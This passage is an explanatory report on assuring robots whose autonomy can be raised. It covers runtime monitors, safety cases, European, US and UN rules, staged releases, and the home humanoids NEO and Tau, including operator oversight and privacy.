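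They then tested the robot in increasingly realistic settings. In the laboratory, its recognition software classified 94 per cent of cases correctly, above the 70 per cent that their risk analysis required. They next tested the robot outdoors, and then in a polytunnel, where they only simulated the ultraviolet treatment.

For daily operation, the engineers wrote requirements in FRET and used another tool to turn them into small monitoring programs that can halt the robot or raise an alert. They also use records of near misses and unexpected situations to correct the models, the requirements and the robot. According to Adam and colleagues, only 8 per cent of relevant papers combine model checking with monitoring in this way.

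Distinguishing trained from untrained people makes the farm robot more efficient, but it also makes a dangerous error possible. If the software mistakes a visitor at middle distance for a trained worker, the robot keeps the light on. The overall figure of 94 per cent doesn't measure how often that happens. A monitor that relies on the same recognition software wouldn't report the error, because the robot's response would be correct for a trained worker.

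Monitoring also covers only what actually happens. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes this limit as a trade-off for precise information about the robot's behaviour.

Monitors can check assumptions as well as requirements. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes monitors that detect when the surroundings no longer match the assumptions behind an earlier proof. The inspection robot could measure its braking rate at every stop. If the rate fell below the value in the stopping calculation, the robot would lower its speed limit and call for maintenance. It could also log every rise in its level of autonomy with the approval, so that people could find an unapproved rise even if nobody got hurt.

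### Assembling the safety case

A safety case has to show which result supports which claim, and a folder of test reports doesn't show that. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) use Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing the argument as a diagram. The notation has six main elements, shown here with examples from the inspection robot.

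| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The robot is acceptably safe under supervised autonomy on shared walkways |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution | The evidence for a claim | The model-checking result and the radio-failure test |
| Context | How to interpret a claim | This plant, this software version, one operator per robot, at most 0.44 metres per second |
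| Assumption | What the argument takes as true | Only the operator can send a confirmation |
| Justification | Why a step is acceptable | Process plants allow a tenfold reduction for an operator with a clear alarm |

Writing out the argument exposes its weak points. For instance, the justification in the table relies on an alarm, but the robot's operator gets no alarm for a recognition error. The designers therefore have to support the justification with their own takeover trials or claim less. The assumption about confirmations leads a reviewer to ask who else can log in at the desk.

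Evidence also goes out of date, for example when engineers change the mode logic after the model check and the diagram still points to the old result. With Yan and colleagues' tools, an engineer writes each software requirement in restricted English, and the tools turn it into a formal statement, run a suitable checker and put the result into the safety case. The tools can repeat these steps without help after a design change, but a person has to rewrite any requirement that changes.

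The takeover trials are harder to repeat than checks that a tool can run. A new screen layout, a higher speed or longer watch periods could each change how often operators miss a hazard. The safety case should therefore list the changes that invalidate a trial's result, so that no one relies on an unsupported miss rate after a routine software update.

### Signs of a bad check

A reviewer can often find the weakest part of a safety case by asking how the model represents the person. In the handover study, the person had zero probability of becoming bored or distracted and always looked, pulled and held the leg correctly. Webster and colleagues state these assumptions openly, and they were reasonable for studying the robot's reliability. In a takeover analysis, they would leave out the main hazard. The reviewer can ask the team to run the model again with an operator who never responds. The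 inspection robot should still meet its approval and heartbeat requirements. Any requirement that fails in this run depends on the operator, so the safety case needs evidence from human trials that it will be met.

Takeovers announced in advance are another warning sign. If the operator is told "You will take control after the second pump", the test can show whether the joystick works and whether the operator can steer, but not whether the operator would have noticed the danger. Seeing a technician carry a dummy to the test area gives the operator much the same advance notice.

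An override should not depend on the software it overrides. The reviewer can trace the stop command from the button to the brakes and mark every program it passes through. If the main computer is on that path, a crash could disable the button while the robot is still moving. The reviewer can test for this in a few seconds by deliberately crashing the computer while the robot drives slowly across an empty yard.

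Reviewers should also be suspicious of a perfect score until the team shows how often the test could have failed. If a report lists no violations of the stop requirement, the reviewer should ask how many times somebody pressed stop while the robot was moving, and how many of those presses came during a radio failure.

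## What the rules require, and what changes when autonomy is raised

Some approval rules require less evidence that a robot is safe when a person stays in control. A maker can avoid part of the review if a surgeon makes every movement, a driver keeps watching the road or a soldier chooses the target. But regulators usually reduce the requirements more for a person who makes the decisions than for one who only watches, and Europe's new machinery rules barely reduce them for a person watching remotely.

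### The European rules for machinery

As of October 2026, a company that sells the inspection robot in the European Union still has to meet the Machinery Directive of 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Robots already on the market under the directive may stay there.

The regulation treats remote driving and autonomy separately. A remote driver guides the machine's movement. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if it receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or gets no validation signal within a set time. The inspection robot's heartbeat signal meets the last requirement.

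Autonomous mobile machinery has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator constantly interacting with it. A supervisor may monitor it remotely through what the regulation calls a supervisory function. The function must show the machine's movement completely and accurately, and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the working area is visible and the protective devices work. The machine's control system must still perform the safety functions by itself, so the supervisor cannot override a protective stop by ordering a start.

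This makes it hard for the inspection robot's designers to claim the tenfold reduction in risk they hoped to credit to their operator. Their safety case relies on the operator watching continuously for workers whom the software has misclassified. On a plain reading of the regulation, the operator cannot replace a safety function in autonomous mode. The regulation also requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. The designers would have to use the protective stop, the speed limit and the choice of route to control the risk of collision, and offer the operator as an extra layer of protection.

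| Rule from January 2027 | The inspection robot | What the designers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous machine works in a protected enclosure, detects people and obstacles, or both | Locked tank yard; laser scanner on the walkways | Show that the scanner detects someone lying down or leaning out from a platform |
| A supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to safety | The operator can take the joystick at any time | Treat the joystick as a switch to remote driving, with all the rules for drivers |
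| The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive | It brakes when the heartbeat stops | Keep the link working on night rounds too, and name someone who receives the alerts |
| A restored connection must not cause an unexpected start | It goes to Stopped | Nothing further |

For most machinery, the manufacturer assesses its own product, but an independent body must take part if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This rule, too, applies regardless of how much control a person has. If the designers replaced the scanner in the protective stop with camera software that kept learning to recognise workers, an outside assessor would have to examine that system, even if an operator watched the robot constantly. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is open to dispute whether the term covers a neural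 network that stops learning before sale.

The EU's AI Act could also have applied its technical rules for high-risk systems to machines that use artificial intelligence in their safety functions. An amendment changed this on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European work on occupational risks. The European Commission must now add the corresponding requirements, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission does so, makers will not know exactly what oversight of a machine involves.

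In January 2026, manufacturers urged the Commission to postpone several provisions because the standards that explain them would come too late (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026). According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, these provisions included the rules on control systems with varying levels of autonomy. In September, the Commission still planned for the rules to apply from January 2027.

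One of the disputed provisions requires a log of "interventions" and of safety software versions, which must run for five years after each software upload. In context, an intervention probably means someone altering the software, so the log may not give designers a record of operators taking over.

### The standards for industrial and service robots

Following a standard can simplify the legal argument. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026. But that listing gives the presumption only under the old directive, and it lapses on 20 January 2027. The new regulation requires a separate listing for the same presumption.

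Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers their installation. The 2025 edition gives more detailed requirements for safety functions and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. It sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, so a powerful arm stays in the same class even when a person controls it. The inspection robot's designers could use parts of the standard for the valve arm, but would need other standards for driving.

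ISO 18497, a four-part standard for agricultural machines that are partially automated, semi-autonomous or autonomous, is a closer model for adjustable autonomy. The Commission's September list includes all four parts. One covers the zones where these machines work, and another covers verification.

The nearest standard for a home robot is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, robots that assist a person's movement and robots that carry people. ISO's revision widens the scope to service robots in general. Buyers therefore need to know which edition the assessor used, and a certificate that gives only the number 13482 omits this.

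### Surgical robots in the United States

Medical regulators have long approved machines that a person controls directly. In the da Vinci surgical system, for example, the instruments follow the hands of a surgeon sitting at a console. Makers of such systems usually apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through a 510(k) submission, which must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

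This route spares makers premarket approval, in which they must show safety and effectiveness with evidence from the device itself, normally including clinical trials. The route still requires engineering tests, and sometimes clinical data. The surgeon's role also adds work. The FDA expects usability tests in which surgeons carry out critical tasks, because a confusing console could injure a patient even if every motor worked perfectly.

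When deciding whether a device can take the shorter 510(k) route, the FDA considers how risky it is and whether its differences from the older device raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The route does not require direct control by a surgeon. Software that placed stitches by itself could well raise such questions. Yet ROBODOC, which cuts the cavity for a hip implant along a planned path while the surgeon supervises, obtained 510(k) clearance in 2008 after trials in patients. A more autonomous device can therefore need more clinical evidence and still take the shorter route.

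### Driver assistance and automated driving

Under the United Nations rules that many countries use, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it is sold. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible and keeps watching. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the driver may look away from the road but must be available to take over.

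The maker of an assistance system must show that the car detects a disengaged driver, gives escalating warnings and responds if the driver remains inactive. The maker must also avoid misleading drivers about what the system can do, and monitor how the system performs in service. It does not have to prove that the car can handle the whole driving task alone, so the review of the driving software is lighter, but it has to provide evidence about the driver that a fully automated car would not need.

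For automated lane keeping, the maker has to provide additional evidence covering the period when nobody is watching. It has to show that the system does not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the driver has to take over, the car normally allows at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, and it must drive safely throughout. A recorder logs when the system was active and when it requested a takeover.

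A car that offers both functions needs approval for each. The UN's drafters have since prepared a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and reports from vehicles in use.

### Weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it still counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

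Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if its designers did not intend any of its modes to work autonomously. Whether a weapon with adjustable autonomy needs these approvals therefore depends on its most independent mode, even if that mode is rarely used.

Supervision alone is enough for an exemption in a few cases. One is the defence of a crewed ship or base against an attack too fast or too large for people to handle, provided that the weapon does not select people as targets. The person only watches, as in the inspection robot's Supervised mode, but the task is narrow and defensive.

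The exemption removes the senior review, but both kinds of weapon still need realistic tests of hardware and software. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its connection, it must not choose new targets. This resembles the inspection robot's rule that losing the radio never raises its autonomy. The directive is internal policy, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, so compliance does not certify that a weapon is safe.

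### When the maker raises the level after sale

Suppose the inspection robot has worked under supervision for two years, and its maker now wants it to drive unsupervised on shared walkways at night. The legal rules for such a change depend on who planned the change and what the change requires.

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong. If the chemical plant's own engineers unlocked the night mode and added a scanner to make it safe, the plant could become the legal manufacturer. Consumers who modify their own robots for their own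 use do not take on these duties.

The definition leaves a gap, because removing the operator could raise the risk without requiring a new protective device. A planned update is also not a substantial modification. But if the maker planned the night mode from the start, it must still assess that mode, because the original risk assessment must cover the intended uses. For self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy, the assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from their intended evolution.

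American medical law lets a maker get some changes authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the maker will test them. Changes within an authorised plan need no new submission. Such a plan might cover retraining the software that outlines a nerve on the surgeon's screen, but letting the robot cut without the surgeon's hands on the controls would probably need a new submission.

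Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes, including regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything that worked before. A variant of an approved autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets differ substantially.

### Why supervised hours may not carry over

The record used as evidence for the inspection robot's night mode has to include the dangerous actions that operators cut short, even though there have been no injuries in two years.

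Suppose operators intervened 40 times in 10,000 hours (all figures for this robot are illustrative). Engineers reconstruct the scenes in simulation. In 22 of them the robot would have corrected itself, in 12 it would have hit something, and in 6 the result depends on how a worker would have moved. The record therefore contains between 12 and 18 dangerous actions, and a cautious safety case uses 18.

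Operators also help in ways that don't show up in records of stop-button presses. They may delay a round until a maintenance crew has left, or phone a worker to move a trolley. Once the operators are gone, the robot meets crowded walkways and misplaced trolleys that rarely appear in its operating records.

A fall in the number of interventions can also be misleading. Suppose an update reduces dangerous actions from 10 to 8 per thousand hours, while complacency raises the share that operators miss from 10 to 40 per cent. Recorded interventions then fall from 9 to 4.8, or by almost half, although dangerous actions have fallen by only a fifth. The maker therefore has to read the intervention count alongside the results of the staged hazards and the number of times the protective stop acted.

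Software updates divide the record further. If the robot ran five versions during its 10,000 hours, perhaps only the last 1,500 were on the version now on sale. The driving evidence may still apply after an update to the gauge reader, but it may not after the software that recognises workers is retrained. The retrained network may make fewer mistakes overall but new ones in scenes it used to handle correctly.

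Scenes recorded during past interventions make good regression tests. Engineers can run every new version on each scene, but they should keep some scenes out of the training data. A network trained on all 40 scenes will probably pass all 40, which is little evidence that it will handle a new one.

### Building evidence for the next step

A useful intervention record gives the time and number of interventions, the software version, the active mode, the robot's speed, what its software had detected and planned, and the operator's reason for stepping in. The few seconds before an intervention matter most, because they show whether the robot was already correcting itself. The record should include interventions that turned out to be unnecessary, since a robot that alarms its operators every day may be doing something they cannot predict.

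Engineers can also run new software without letting it control the robot, record what it proposes, and compare that with how the operator drove. Many of the differences will be harmless, such as passing a bucket on the left instead of the right. The engineers look for cases where the operator stopped for a worker and the new software would have driven on.

Such recordings do not show the consequences of the software's own choices, so only the first disagreement in each scene is easy to interpret. The engineers need a simulation or a closed test area to see what the software's choice would lead to. Agreement between the operator and the software can also mislead, because both may overlook someone. Location tags on the workers' helmets or fixed cameras could provide an independent check.

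In a variant of this trial, the robot carries out each proposal once the operator approves it, which does show the consequences of the robot's choices. Operators may start to approve everything, so the test team can add a few bad proposals that the robot will not carry out, even if approved, and count how many the operator approves.

Eventually the robot has to act without the person, and a limited release restricts how much harm it can do then. For the inspection robot, the steps might be:

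| Step | Where and how fast | Who is watching | What sends the robot back a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | All walkways, at the approved speed | The operator drives | The software proposes driving towards a person |
| Escorted driving | One wide walkway at night, 0.3 m/s | Someone beside the robot, with a stop button | The escort has to prevent contact |
| Driving alone | The same walkway, hours and speed | Nobody watches; a person on call receives alerts | Any contact, or a protective stop that nobody can explain |
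| Wider use | One more walkway or a higher speed, never both at once | A person on call | The same events, or an intervention rate above the agreed limit |

The escort lets the robot finish a clumsy turn that a remote operator would have interrupted, which gives some evidence of how the robot behaves without intervention. The low speed limits the harm if the turn goes wrong.

Limited releases can reveal frequent faults, but they are poor evidence that rare ones are absent. Four hours a night for three months gives about 360 hours, far too few to support a claim that a fault occurs only once in a million hours. A limited release can justify the next small increase in autonomy, but the safety argument still rests mostly on the protective stop. The maker should also keep enough trained operators to return to the previous level of autonomy, so that the release remains a trial.

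### Home humanoids: NEO and Tau

Two San Francisco Bay Area companies are now taking these steps in people's homes. One of them, 1X, sells NEO, a humanoid for household chores. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page, an owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through any chore it does not yet know, and NEO learns while doing the chore. The Robot Report says early access costs $20,000, with delivery in 2026.

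OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reported that 1X planned to deliver NEO by December and had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. That matters for safety as well as value, because an expert who connects only for scheduled sessions cannot catch mistakes between them, so NEO has to be safe alone then. Hours of guided laundry folding would show that it can learn the chore but would provide little evidence that it is safe without supervision.

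Tau Robotics uses people more continuously. In late July 2026, it began sending humanoids to clean San Francisco homes for $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot programme open to 1,000 households. Remote technicians supervise the AI through virtual-reality goggles and step in when a robot gets stuck. Humans also decide most of where it vacuums. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that one trained operator controls the robot throughout a visit. The service was still by invitation only, and Tau used most of its eight humanoids for development.

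The technicians are part of the safety design. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that they watch to keep people and robots from getting too close, and can put a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. Lying down is a reasonable safe state for a machine that might otherwise fall, provided nobody is underneath. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the same report that humanoids are heavy, can thrash as they try to get up after a fall, and can pinch someone who tries to lift them, and he would keep them away from children.

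Tau also limits the work the robots do. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that they don't do jobs that involve ladders, outdoor work, biohazards, medication or cash, and that an adult has to stay at home for the whole visit. These conditions are sensible for an early release, although an adult in the next room doesn't have the technician's view or training.

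Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, when the robots are self-sufficient enough. He also told CBS News that the company is "not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are". That is honest and normal for a pilot, but the date is therefore best read as a business forecast. To make it a safety criterion, Tau would have to list the functions its technicians perform, such as judging distances to children and choosing when the robot should lie down, and show what will perform each one after the technicians are gone.

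Tau hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. At one hour each, that would supply 52,000 hours of data a year. By the test-hour arithmetic given earlier, a year without a dangerous action would rule out only rates above about one in 17,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. At 1,000 hours a week, there could still be a dangerous action roughly every 17 weeks.

These companies face few formal checks before they raise their robots' level of autonomy. No US federal agency approves ordinary household robots for safety before they are sold. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Its rules on supervision therefore might not cover a humanoid sold to a family, although other product-safety law would apply. KQED reports on a proposed county permit for commercial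 humanoids, whose sponsor wants the data to help officials assess fires and other safety risks. If permit holders also had to report interventions per hour and software versions, officials could track how quickly companies were withdrawing their operators.

### What remote operators see

To protect people, a remote operator has to see inside their homes. Tau's robots have cameras on the head and both wrists. According to KTVU, the live operator, the engineering team, and contractors who store and process the data may see the footage, as may supervisors and support staff if there is a complaint or problem. Goldberg said the cameras may also capture receipts and bills.

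Customers cannot opt out of the recording, because Tau trains its models on it. The company keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. It does not blur faces, but it promises not to run facial recognition or sell personal information. According to The Gadgeteer (2026), Tau's terms also give the company a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, even after a customer closes the account.

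NEO's early buyers accept a similar exchange. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that they must agree to let 1X employees with virtual-reality headsets see into the home and control the robot. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, said the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. The Robot Report adds that NEO can blur people's faces and that owners can set zones it will never enter. Scheduling the experts also limits when a stranger is watching, which Tau's continuous supervision cannot do.

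Measures that protect privacy can weaken safety. Tau switches off its robots' microphones to keep household conversations private. The operator can speak to the household but cannot hear anyone, including somebody who shouts "stop" from behind the robot. The household needs another way to stop the robot immediately, such as a large button on its back.

Some privacy protections also depend on the operator. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can mark other places as off-limits. The operator now receives these instructions and keeps the robot out. When the operators leave, the software will have to recognise each boundary by itself, even if somebody has moved the furniture, and its ability to do this will also have to be verified.

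Safety evidence needs some recording, but much less than the companies collect for training. For self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy, the Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year, solely to demonstrate conformity. A home robot could similarly save only the seconds around each intervention, with faces blurred, since a person's body position is usually enough to reconstruct a near miss.

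Guests, children and visiting carers appear in the footage without having agreed to it. Deleting the footage may also be too late to help them, because Tau acknowledges that it cannot "un-train" a model that has learned from a visit. Whoever books the robot should tell everyone in the home before it arrives, and choose a time when those who object can be out.
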